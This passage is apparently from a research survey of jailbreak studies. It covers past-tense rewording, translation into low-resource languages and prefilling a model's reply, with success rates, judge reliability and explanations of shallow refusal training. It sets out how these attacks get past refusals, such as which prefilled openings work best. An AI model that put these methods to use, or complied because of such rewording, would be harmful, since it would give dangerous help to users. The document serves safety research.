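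Researchers at OpenAI had the same problem interpreting their own tests of the two models. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) combined many-shot jailbreaking with requests from StrongREJECT, a published set of harmful questions. The attack succeeded on less than 5% of the original requests but on up to 25% of the past-tense versions. More reasoning time didn't appear to help with the past-tense versions. After reading samples, the researchers decided that the task was too ambiguous for the results to show a clear failure of robustness. In one example, the automatic grader had marked a general account of how people used to plagiarize academic work as assistance with wrongdoing, but the researchers found nothing illegal in it. They were assessing their employer's models, but they published the example so that readers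 could judge it.

In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often automatic judges make this kind of mistake. They collected 330 replies from GPT-4o mini to 11 kinds of jailbreak, left out the obvious refusals, and had people label whether each reply fully answered the original harmful question. They then applied the judging method from the past-tense paper, with GPT-4o mini in place of GPT-4. The method flagged 138 replies as successful jailbreaks, but the human labelers agreed on only 55 (about 40%).

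That figure can't be used to correct the 2024 results, because Huang and colleagues used a different judge model, counted only complete answers and had already removed the easiest cases. Their test still shows that a judge can mistake a relevant but harmless reply for a jailbreak, and questions about the past tend to draw such replies. For GPT-4o, the 65% success rate from the stricter Llama-3 70B judge is therefore probably a better estimate of how often the attack extracted harmful detail than the 88% from the GPT-4 judge. Even at 65%, the attack succeeded much more often than direct requests did.

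### Re-tests on later models

Tense still affected refusal in models from late 2025 and 2026. The results don't show whether the effect has weakened, because researchers have used such different requests and judges.

The most direct re-test, *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (Said and Sani, 2025), covers three proprietary models, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Said and Sani wrote 60 harmful requests based on threats in West Africa, including local kinds of fraud, homemade firearms, exam cheating and election interference. They put each request into the present, past and future tense, and a fourth form that mixed periods of time, in both English and Hausa. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the 1,440 replies.

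| Model | Present tense | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 38.3% | 83.3% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.3% | 91.7% | 58.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 85.0% | 43.3% |

All three models complied most often with requests about the past and least often with requests about the future, and the order was the same in Hausa. Across both languages, the compliance rates were 84.4% for the past, 60.0% for the present and 42.8% for the future. GPT-5.1 complied with 27 more of the 60 English requests when they were about the past than when they were about the present, a difference too large to explain by chance.

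The 84.4% is not directly comparable to GPT-4o's 88% in 2024, because Said and Sani's models already complied with most present-tense requests, whereas GPT-4o had refused 99% of direct ones. Some of the new requests, such as those about cheating in exams or tampering with electricity meters, also concern milder harms than bombs or malware, and developers may not have trained their models to refuse them as firmly. The increase over the present-tense rate is therefore more informative than the past-tense rate alone.

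Putting requests in the future tense raised success rates over direct requests in 2024 but lowered them in the re-test. The baseline wording may explain the difference. Many of the 2024 requests were instructions that the rewording turned into questions. Said and Sani's present-tense versions could already be questions, so changing the tense altered less. If so, the re-test isolates the effect of tense better than the original experiment did.

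The automatic judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched the human labels on 86.7% of the 270 replies that two experts checked. Most of its errors were harmful replies that it rated safe. It was also lenient towards Gemini 3 Pro, a model from its own family. In a sample that GPT-4o also judged, Gemini 2.5 Flash rated 26% of Gemini 3 Pro's replies safe, while GPT-4o rated 18% safe. Correcting for this leniency would raise Gemini 3 Pro's rates of harmful replies but barely change the other two models' rates.

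On 200 of the 480 prompts, all three models gave an unsafe reply. If the models had failed independently at their overall rates, that would have happened on about 129. Said and Sani see this as a sign of a blind spot common to different training methods. But part of the excess reflects the mix of prompts, since easy prompts and past-tense prompts are more likely to succeed on any model.

Smaller developers' models show a similar difference between tenses. garak, a tool that scans language models for vulnerabilities, includes tests for both the past and the future tense, and AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, records results for two of these models. Liquid AI's LFM2-24B-A2B passed 46 of 256 past-tense tests (18.0%) and, in a separate record, 103 of 256 future-tense tests (40.2%). Essential AI's rnj-1-instruct passed 39 of 256 past-tense tests (15.2%). The detector appears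 to look only for typical refusal phrases, so a harmless answer without one would count as a failure. The records also give no rate for direct requests. They are better evidence of a difference between past and future tense than of how often the attack yields something harmful. The effect may extend beyond text, since *PAST2HARM* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026) reports it in models that generate images.

Huang and colleagues ran their 11 jailbreaks, including the past tense, on 12 Llama and GPT models and scored the replies by their stricter standard. The attacks were generally less successful on newer models, and the decline was clearest between models of the same family. Some attacks that restate the request did much worse than their inventors had reported, because the replies no longer answered the original question. The overall decline was measured across all 11 attacks, so it doesn't show how much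 less successful the past-tense attack became.

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) ran a related test on Anthropic's 2026 models, using persuasive rewordings. Each was tried once, without feedback from earlier failures, and an attempt succeeded only if at least four of five judges called the reply harmful. The success rate was 3.00% on Claude Opus 4.8, 0.42% on Claude Fable 5 and 7.63% on its successor, Fable 5.1. These rates are far below GPT-4o's 57% on a first past-tense attempt, but persuasion is a different change of wording and the judging was stricter. The models didn't all face the same set of attacks, so the higher rate for Fable 5.1 is only a tentative sign that resistance to rewording can weaken from one version to the next.

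## Tests across vendors with requests in low-resource languages

Anyone can translate a request with free software. In 2023, doing this got past GPT-4's refusals about half the time in some languages. In tests from 2026, it rarely worked on the best-defended proprietary models but still worked on many open-weight ones.

### GPT-4 and ChatGPT in 2023

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to translate the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench into 12 languages. They gave each translation once to GPT-4, which was set to always choose the most probable next token, and translated the replies back into English. Human annotators labelled each reply as compliance, refusal or unclear. GPT-4 complied with just under 1% of the instructions in English, 53% in Zulu and 43% in Scots Gaelic. It complied with less than 15% in each of the eight high-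 and mid-resource languages.

The four low-resource languages together reached 79%, but this figure counts an instruction as a success if any one of its four translations worked. If the four outcomes were independent, the single-language rates would predict

1 − (0.47 × 0.57 × 0.71 × 0.84) ≈ 84%

so 79% is roughly what four separate tries would give. Counted the same way, the mid-resource languages reached 22% and the high-resource ones 11%.

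| Language | Complied | Refused | Unclear | Refusals as a share of clear replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% | 24% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% | 51% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% | 14% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% | 53% |
| Bengali | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% | 86% |
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% | 99% |

An unclear reply was either nonsense or contained neither harmful content nor a refusal. GPT-4 sometimes repeated phrases, took a computer "script" for a theatre play, or merely identified the language and translated the request into English. If c is the share of replies that are clear, and r is the share of clear replies that are refusals, then

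attack success rate = c × (1 − r)

A model can have a low attack success rate because it refuses or because it can't follow the request. GPT-4 complied with harmful instructions almost as rarely in Guarani as in Bengali, yet it refused 81% of them in Bengali and only 18% in Guarani. It refused least often in Hmong, but the attack success rate didn't show this because many of its replies were unclear.

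In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested the same version of GPT-4, along with ChatGPT, on 315 requests that native speakers translated into nine languages. The researchers classed each language by its share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as high-resource (above 1%), medium-resource (0.1% to 1%) or low-resource (below 0.1%). They submitted each request once on its own and once with a popular English role-play jailbreak attached. They used GPT-4 to judge the replies after translation into English.

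| Languages | ChatGPT, plain request | GPT-4, plain request | ChatGPT, with jailbreak | GPT-4, with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6% | 1.0% | 72.1% | 28.3% |
| High-resource | 4.3% | 3.6% | 81.9% | 40.2% |
| Medium-resource | 11.3% | 4.1% | 81.5% | 37.1% |
| Low-resource | 14.9% | 10.2% | 79.4% | 44.8% |

For plain requests, unsafe replies were about three times as common in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. With the jailbreak instruction attached, ChatGPT gave unsafe replies about 80% of the time at every resource level, probably because that instruction largely determined its response. Translating the instruction as well cut ChatGPT's average rate of unsafe replies from 81% to 59%, with the largest drop in low-resource languages. Deng and colleagues suggest that the rate fell because ChatGPT did not fully understand the translated instruction.

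Deng and colleagues' plain-request rates look far lower than those of Yong and colleagues, but the two studies closely agree on some of the languages they share. GPT-4's rate in Bengali was 13.3% in one study and 12.7% in the other, and its rate in Arabic was 3.7% and 3.5%. Much of the difference comes from the choice of languages, since Deng and colleagues' low-resource group was Bengali, Swahili and Javanese.

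The tests also covered open-weight models, where poor comprehension can make a model look safer. Vicuna, which had no specific safety tuning, gave unsafe replies to 57% of English requests but only 29% of those in low-resource languages. The drop doesn't reflect greater caution, since 62% of its low-resource replies were irrelevant or garbled. Llama 2's unsafe rate of 1.7% in the same languages is also hard to interpret, because a third of its replies were invalid.

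### Proprietary models in 2026

Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, tested requests from Deng and colleagues' set on seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. They used English, Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu, kept only the 47 best machine translations, and labelled the replies by hand. Only DeepSeek-V3, whose weights are public, gave harmful replies to more than 10% of requests in any language (17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili). Every model had its lowest rate in English, but the differences between languages weren't statistically significant. With so few requests, the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

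Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation has become much less effective since 2023, but the evidence for this is better for Zulu than for Swahili. GPT-4 complied with 53% of Zulu requests in 2023, and neither OpenAI model in the newer test exceeded 10%, although the two studies used different requests. For Swahili, they cite a 2023 rate of 83.49% harmful replies from ChatGPT, but those requests had the role-play jailbreak attached. Deng and colleagues measured 7.94% for plain Swahili requests, so there is little sign of a decline in that language.

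Conversations over several turns worked far better in every language. Native speakers who corrected the translations and adapted to the model's replies raised the success rate by about 12 points in Xhosa and 13 in Zulu. Marx and Dunaiski attribute these gains to better translations. But human testers in English, who had nothing to translate, also gained 15 points over the automated conversations, so adapting to the replies may explain much of the improvement in Xhosa and Zulu.

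*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) covers newer proprietary models alongside open-weight ones. It compares each model's safety score on 670 English prompts with its score on 2,680 prompts in four languages, including English, with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored the maximum of 1.00 on both sets. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.65 in English to 0.53 on the multilingual set, and the open-weight Llama 3 8B fell from 0.61 to 0.53. Grok 4.3 and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B scored the same on both sets, and two DeepSeek models scored slightly higher on the multilingual set.

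The average drop was 0.03, excluding the two models with perfect scores. A quarter of the larger set is in English, so the drop for the other three languages alone would be about 0.04. Proprietary and open-weight models dropped by about the same amount. These scores pool the languages, so they can't show whether models are less safe in languages with less training data.

### Open-weight models in 2026

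Small open-weight models show the clearest drop in refusals from high- to low-resource languages. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B in 23 languages, sorted by the same Common Crawl thresholds. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource ones and 43.9% in low-resource ones. Gemma's refusal rate fell least, from 94.5% in high-resource languages to 70.3% in low-resource ones, while Qwen's fell from 85.6% to 28.8%. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each reply was a refusal and agreed with human labels on 92.5% of a sample of 600.

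*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) found an even steeper gradient using 385 AdvBench instructions in 18 languages. The attack success rate against Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 8% in the highest of four resource tiers to nearly 80% in the lowest, and reached 100% in Yoruba. In the lowest tier, the rate averaged about 55% against Qwen2.5-7B and about 35% against the multilingual model Aya-Expanse-8B.

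These rates are best read as upper limits on harmful compliance. Ifebi and colleagues counted a reply as a success if an automatic judge didn't classify it as a refusal. They first removed replies that were very short, badly encoded or in the wrong language, but a fluent reply that misunderstood the request would still have counted as a success, as would one that only translated the request into English. Yong and colleagues would have labelled both kinds of reply "unclear".

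Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, used a stricter measure on newer and mostly larger models. They replaced the harmful terms in published English requests with blanks, translated the templates, and filled the blanks with harmful terms in each language. Their judge, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, counted only unsafe compliance as a success. Two other judges found the same overall pattern in a sample of 5,000 replies.

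| Open-weight model | HarmBench, original English | HarmBench, translated | WildGuard, original English | WildGuard, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 2.8% | 10.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 6.7% | 5.6% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 3.2% | 14.2% |

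The researchers took requests from HarmBench and WildGuard and extended them to 60 and 44 languages, respectively. Olmo and Apertus complied more often after translation in nearly every language. Llama complied most often in English, while Qwen and GPT-OSS stayed below 1% throughout. The translated requests also contain new harmful terms, so differences of a few points shouldn't be attributed to language alone. The choice of term mattered a good deal, because testing only one version of each template would have missed about half of the templates that got past a model in at least one version.

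All three studies tested Llama-3.1-8B, and their differing results show how much the method matters. Aziz and colleagues found that it failed to refuse 67.5% of harmful requests in low-resource languages, and Ifebi and colleagues found that it failed to refuse nearly 80%. Neuwinger and colleagues measured 15.9% unsafe compliance on HarmBench, but their average includes high-resource languages, and their judge didn't count confused replies as compliance.

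The gradient therefore persists in small open-weight models, even if counting every non-refusal makes it somewhat steeper. In larger open-weight models, the gradient varies by model, and an average over dozens of languages can hide a serious failure in a few of them. The evidence for proprietary models is more limited, and their remaining gap on plain translated requests appears small.

### Whether refusal carries over better between languages than between tenses

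Andriushchenko and Flammarion claim that refusal training carries over better between languages than between tenses. They cite Dang and colleagues, who found that RLHF in English carries over to other languages, and Li, Yong and Bach, who reported the same for training against toxic text. Yong and Bach had also worked on the 2023 translation test on GPT-4. To explain the transfer, Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite Wendler and colleagues, who argue that models trained mostly on English convert other languages internally into something close to English. But Andriushchenko and Flammarion also list low-resource languages among the inputs to which refusal training fails to generalize, so by their own account the claim has limits.

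The amount of data in each language largely explains where those limits lie. Aziz and colleagues found that refusal fell by only nine points from high- to medium-resource languages, but by 35 points from medium- to low-resource ones. This is what we'd expect if a model needs a certain amount of text in a language before it connects the words to concepts it learned in English. Neuwinger and colleagues found further evidence of transfer when they trained open models on multilingual refusals. Safety improved almost as much in languages missing from the training data as in those it included.

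But models also differ in ways that data per language can't explain. Gemma-2-9B refused 86% of harmful requests in Swahili and 55% in Burmese, while Qwen2.5-7B refused 23% in Swahili and 30% in Burmese. The form of writing matters too. When Ifebi and colleagues wrote Korean requests in Latin letters, Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse 99% of them, although Korean is a fairly well-resourced language. The model has probably seen much less Korean in that form. (Some of these replies may also be misunderstandings.)

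Scarce data can't explain the past-tense failure, because English text is full of the past tense. A model has to represent tense somewhere, but it could still represent the danger of a topic the same way in questions about the past and the present, so the failure doesn't imply that each tense needs its own representation of harm.

In their re-test, Said and Sani varied both the tense and the language of the same requests, so the two effects can be compared directly. Changing the English requests from present to past tense raised the three models' average compliance by about 29 points. The combined figures imply that translating the present-tense requests into Hausa, a low-resource language, raised it by only about 6. For past- and future-tense requests, compliance was about 5 and 7 points lower, respectively, in Hausa than in English. In these models, refusal carried over better between languages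 than between tenses. However, the re-test covered only one low-resource language and three strong models, which probably handle Hausa much better than GPT-4 handled Zulu in 2023.

Some evidence also supports shared representations across languages. Wang and colleagues found that a refusal direction taken from English works in other languages, but *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) questions whether this holds for low-resource languages, since Yoruba was an outlier. Even where languages share representations, a model may detect harm in a translated request too weakly to refuse it.

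### Not understood, not recognised or not refused

When a model doesn't refuse a translated request, it may not have understood the request, may have understood it without recognising the harm, or may have recognised the harm and answered anyway. Only the last two are likely to produce a harmful answer that someone could use. The first mostly produces confused replies, so labelling those separately, as Yong and colleagues did, is a simple first step towards telling these cases apart.

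Testers can also check how often a model refuses harmless requests in the same language. Aziz and colleagues found that their models refused only 9.8% of harmless requests on average in low-resource languages, so the models weren't refusing at random. But in Yoruba, Qwen2.5-7B refused 43.5% of harmful requests and 39.8% of harmless ones. A tester who looked only at the harmful requests would credit the model with a partial safeguard, even though it barely distinguished between the two. A low refusal rate on harmless requests doesn't prove that a model understood them unless its answers are also correct.

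This test is more informative when harmful and harmless requests are closely matched. Neuwinger and colleagues filled the same templates with harmless terms and found that GPT-OSS-20B refused 32% to 45% of the resulting prompts. Its very low attack success rate therefore partly reflects general caution. However, these figures may overstate how often it refuses harmless requests, because human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked.

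Refusal rates can't show whether a model recognised a request as harmful, so Aziz and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from activations in ten high-resource languages and measured how far the activations for requests in other languages extended along it. They reported the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one (0.5 is chance). The AUC was above 0.85 for most languages, including some in which the model seldom refused. Harmful requests in low-resource languages still scored lower along the direction than those in high-resource languages, which suggests that the harmfulness signal was present but too weak. Adding the direction to the activations restored refusal in many cases, and low-resource languages needed a larger addition.

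This is good evidence that some failures happen after the model recognizes harm, though it is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Ifebi and colleagues also found harmfulness easy to read in their first three resource tiers, but in Yoruba and Zulu, accuracy fell close to chance in the models' later layers. Their test was harder in one respect, because each harmless request had the same structure and length as its harmful partner. Aziz and colleagues didn't use matched pairs, so their direction may partly track topic or style. The two teams also took their main measurements at different layers.

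The mix of causes also differs between models. Aziz and colleagues built a classifier on these activations, gave it 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each low-resource language, and added the harmfulness direction whenever it flagged a request. In 94% of Gemma's remaining failures, the classifier had mistaken the harmful request for a harmless one. In 68% of Qwen's, it had correctly flagged the request, but the model still didn't refuse.

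Even when a model can process every word of a request, recognizing the harm may also depend on local knowledge, such as whether a group named in the request is violent. When Neuwinger and colleagues replaced generic harmful terms with local groups, institutions or events and kept the rest of the wording fixed, the models failed to refuse about equally often, but fewer than half of the requests that got past refusal in either version did so in both.

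With a proprietary model, a tester could instead use separate conversations to have the model translate the request and classify it as harmful or harmless, then compare the results with its reply to the request itself. A correct translation would make it unlikely that the model had failed to understand the request. If the model also classified the request as harmful but had answered it, that would suggest that it recognized the harm and still failed to refuse. This evidence would be weaker than a measurement of activations, because a question about harm may lead the model to detect harm that it missed when given only the request.

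## How refusal depends on the first tokens of the reply

Unlike past-tense and translated requests, which change only what the user asks, prefilling keeps the request in plain English. The tester fixes the first tokens of the reply and lets the model continue from there. When the model then complies, it is unlikely to have missed the harm. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports that a model under a prefill attack represents the request as harmful just as strongly as it represents the requests it refuses. Prefilling therefore tests whether the trained tendency to refuse can still take effect after the reply has begun some other way.

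### What a refusal opening does to the rest of the reply

Aligned models begin almost all their refusals with the same few words. Qi and colleagues found that Gemma-7B opened with "I am unable" in 96.7% of cases. Llama-2-7B was about as uniform, opening with one of two stock phrases. In *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the same Llama model on 50 harmful requests from AdvBench. Every refusal began with the word "I", and 96% shared the next words too.

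To measure the effect of these openings, Qi and colleagues began the base models' replies with them and let the models continue. The table gives the share of the 330 HEx-PHI instructions that led to harmful output.

| Opening written for the base model | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

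When their replies began with the most effective opening, the base models were about as safe as the aligned ones. From ordinary text, base models learn that a writer who begins by declining seldom goes on to help. An apology alone is less effective, probably because it can introduce many things besides a refusal.

So a developer could get nearly all of this measured safety only by making a few opening words more likely, which Qi and colleagues call a shortcut. The experiment shows that the shortcut exists, but not that real safety training uses it.

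Gu and colleagues built a defence that finds the tokens with which an aligned model usually starts its refusals, makes one of them the first token of the reply, and lets the model write the rest. They report substantially less harmful output under eight jailbreaks on four open-weight models. Ordinary text prediction can't fully explain this, because a first token such as "I" could begin an offer of help just as well as a refusal. The aligned model must have learned to continue from that token to a refusal when the request is harmful.

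### Where safety training changed the predictions

Qi and colleagues looked for the shortcut in real aligned models by comparing them with their base versions on harmful answers. They had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo answer the 330 instructions, fed these answers to both versions, and measured the KL divergence between their predictions at each token. In both the Llama and the Gemma pair, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. The aligned model predicts a refusal at the first token and the base model doesn't, but once a harmful answer is under way, the two largely agree on what comes next.

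The drop could also occur because later words in a fluent answer are easier to predict from the preceding text, and two models that are both nearly certain of the next word can't diverge much. But if safety training had affected these later positions, the aligned model would give some probability to breaking off the answer, and the divergence would be higher. It did rise there after the researchers trained Llama on replies that start harmfully and then refuse, so predictable text alone doesn't keep it low. A chat model also differs from its base version in tone and format, so the height of the early peak doesn't measure safety training alone.

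Fine-tuning gives more direct evidence because the researchers changed the models themselves. They trained the aligned Llama further on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. Its rate of harmful output rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates and to 87.9% after six, and its predictions changed most at the first few tokens. They then repeated the training with a penalty that kept the predictions for the first five tokens close to those of the aligned model and constrained later tokens only weakly. This prevented most of the increase in harmful output. Llama's final rate was 4.6% with the penalty and 88.9% without it, and Gemma's was 1.9% with it and 81.6% without it.

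### Why training has little reason to reach later tokens

Neither training on demonstrations nor reinforcement learning gives a model much practice at stopping partway through a harmful answer. Even in ordinary refusals, both methods shape the opening more than the rest.

RLHF penalizes the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour. Suppose that the reward for a harmful request depends only on whether the model refuses, and that the earlier model refuses with probability q. The cheapest way to refuse every time is to keep the earlier model's refusals in their existing proportions and drop all other replies. The total divergence from the earlier model is then

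log(1/q)

which is about 2.3 if q is 0.1. If the first token settles whether a reply is a refusal, the whole of this cost falls on the first token. Changing the predictions after that point would add to the penalty without earning any reward. Gu and colleagues include this penalty among three causes of shallow alignment, along with the human habit of saying no at the start and the influence of early tokens on everything that follows.

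Supervised fine-tuning has no such penalty, but it too may teach the model less at later tokens. Before a model produces probabilities, it gives each token in the vocabulary a score. If the model already assigns probability p to the correct next token, the training signal on that token's score has size

1 − p

If the model gives a refusal's first word a probability of 0.01, that word gets a signal of 0.99, while a later word that the model already predicts with probability 0.99 gets a signal of only 0.01.

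Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, turned this idea into a theorem. If the base model assigns a probability near 1 to each token once a refusal has begun, then fine-tuning at first barely changes its predictions for those tokens. They tested the assumption on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. In the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions in both kinds of reply, but levelled off at around 0.5, well below the theorem's assumed value.

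A token that the model predicts with a probability of 0.5 still provides half of the maximum training signal, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real refusals. But much of that signal may cancel out. If a refusal can continue equally well with either of two words, and the training examples use each word half the time, the examples push the words' scores in opposite directions. A weaker form of the argument probably holds, in which a model that can already write a refusal learns little from the later part of one.

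*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds that early tokens feed into every later prediction, so the parameters behind them receive training signal from many positions. None of these explanations depends on one company's data, so any developer who trains a text predictor on refusals that begin by declining should expect the same weakness. This helps explain why it recurs across vendors.

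### How much of a harmful opening is enough

Qi and colleagues next prefilled the aligned models' replies with the beginnings of the harmful answers. As they lengthened the prefill, the attack success rate rose from near zero to over 50%. For Llama-2-7B, it was 42.1% with five tokens, 51.5% with 10, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40. The first five tokens accounted for most of the rise and the next 35 added only about 15 points, as the shallow alignment account predicts.

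Even a total loss of safety training wouldn't necessarily make every attack succeed. The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful output for only 68.6% of the same instructions, though it might have done so more often with a harmful prefill. The failure of over 40% of the attacks with 40 tokens in place is therefore compatible with shallow alignment.

Harmful openings can also arise by chance. When the researchers varied the settings that control how randomly the software picks tokens, Llama-2-7B gave harmful output for 54.9% of the instructions, although nobody had written any part of its reply. They attribute this to replies that happened not to begin with the usual refusal and then continued with harmful content. The result agrees with the prediction that the source of the opening doesn't matter.

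Later tests gave similar or worse results. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that prefills of 5 to 25 tokens succeeded 49.6% of the time on average across five open-weight models. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found that prefilling 25 tokens cut refusals of AdvBench requests from about 100% to below 10% on open-weight models. With 500 tokens of a harmful answer prefilled, Gemma-2-9B refused at most 1.3% of requests in any of four sets. The researchers counted only refusals, which they detected by searching the next 50 tokens for typical refusal wording. A harmless but evasive continuation would therefore count against the model, so their figures can look worse than Qi and colleagues' even if the model behaves no worse.

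Text later in a reply can also override the opening. Lyu and colleagues inserted a short harmful passage at a random point inside a refusal and let the model continue. The model could switch to a harmful answer even after many tokens of declining. The opening therefore does not decide the outcome alone, although base models' replies mostly stayed safe after a refusal opening. The experiment suggests that first tokens matter because they usually set the direction of a reply, and that more recent text can change it. If so, training a model to keep its refusal openings would not protect against someone who can edit the reply further on.

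### Fifty open-weight models

Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, ran a much broader test at FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute. They tested 50 models from six providers on 179 requests from ClearHarm, a set of plainly harmful requests that deal mainly with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For every request, they tried 23 kinds of prefilled opening in five versions each. They counted a reply as harmful only if two automatic judges both rated it as giving strong, usable help. They withheld the prefilled text from both judges, so that text alone couldn't lead to a harmful rating.

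The researchers counted a kind of opening as successful on a request if any of its five versions worked. They examined six large recent models most closely. The best single kind succeeded on 74% of requests to GLM-4.7 and on over 90% of those to DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking, GPT-OSS-120B and the Instruct version of Qwen3-Next. With all 23 kinds pooled, the success rate approached 100% on nearly every model. The success rate was lowest on the Thinking version of Qwen3-Next, at 32.4% for the best single kind and 75% for all 23 pooled.

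Pooling gives an attacker 115 attempts per request, and repetition alone can get a harmful reply from a weakly trained model. The researchers therefore also sent each request 115 times without a prefill. DeepSeek-R1 still gave at least one harmful reply to 83% of the requests, so prefilling accounts for only a little of its pooled result. Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3-Next models refused most reliably without a prefill, so their results are better evidence of what prefilling adds.

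Larger models generally did no better than smaller ones from the same family, and in the Qwen3-2507 Thinking family they did worse. This agrees with Wei and colleagues' argument that scale would not remove the conflict between refusing and predicting text. But the comparison uses the pooled rates, most of which were so close to 100% that moderate differences between sizes wouldn't show.

The wording of the prefill made a large difference. Across the six recent models, openings that only agreed to help succeeded in 19.6% of cases on average, while those that also named the topic of the request succeeded in 47.1%. The three most effective kinds averaged between 67% and 74%. A case counted as a success if any of five versions worked, so a single generic agreement must have worked between about 4% and 20% of the time on average.

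Both kinds of agreement displace the refusal, yet one worked more than twice as often as the other, and the weaker one usually failed. A simple first-token account does not easily explain this difference, because on that account a model that gets past the refusal opening should go on to give the harmful answer.

Shallow alignment can still explain why an opening that names the topic has a different effect from a generic agreement, if the account is amended. Safety training may barely change later predictions, but the absence of a refusal is not enough to make the continuation harmful. After a generic agreement, the model can offer something harmless or take the agreement back and still produce natural text. Once the reply has named the topic, the most likely continuation is the substance of the answer. In-context conditioning explains the difference more directly, because naming the topic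 is stronger evidence that the assistant is complying than a polite yes is.

Developers may also have trained recent models to recover from the most familiar openings. Testing the same openings on each model's base version would help check this. If the base models also seldom gave harmful answers after a generic agreement, there would be no need to assume special training.

The researchers also compared prefilling with a more drastic method, editing a model's weights to suppress refusal. With five attempts per request, the edited GPT-OSS-120B gave harmful replies to 98.3% of requests, Qwen3-Next Instruct to 91.6% and Qwen3-Next Thinking to 78.2%. The pooled prefills succeeded about as often on the unedited models, but with many more attempts.

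### Prefilling on Claude

Most of the published evidence on proprietary models concerns Anthropic's Claude, because Anthropic let API users prefill replies when few other companies did. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) reported a 100% success rate on every Claude model they tested, from Claude 2.0 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used 50 AdvBench requests and counted an attack as successful only if a GPT-4 judge gave the reply its highest score.

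The researchers combined prefilling with a handwritten jailbreak prompt and allowed repeated attempts, so that rate doesn't measure the effect of prefilling alone. A second attack in the same paper, which gives a rough comparison, used the handwritten prompt without prefilling and added a string of tokens that the researchers had optimized on GPT-4.

| Model | Prompt with optimized string | Prompt with prefilling |
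|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 98% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96% | 100% |

On four of the six models, the attack worked almost every time without prefilling, so prefilling could barely raise the success rate. Only Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Opus show a clear difference. Claude 3 Opus is the clearest case, because Claude 2.1, the most resistant of the series, needed up to 100 attempts per request, and the judge sometimes mistook its harmless replies for harmful ones.

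The result also contrasts with an older one, in which Wei and colleagues could not jailbreak Claude v1.3 by instructing it to begin with an agreeable phrase. A model can refuse an instruction to write a phrase, but it has no such choice when the phrase is already part of its reply. The two studies used different models and requests, so comparing them doesn't show how much this difference matters.

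Zhang and colleagues later tested Claude Sonnet 4 with a harmful answer as the prefill and no jailbreak prompt, which better isolates the effect of prefilling. After 100 prefilled tokens, the model refused fewer than 25% of AdvBench requests. Anthropic also tested for this weakness, and its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 has a section on susceptibility to jailbreaks and prefills. Newer Claude models don't accept prefills from callers, so outsiders can't repeat these tests on them.

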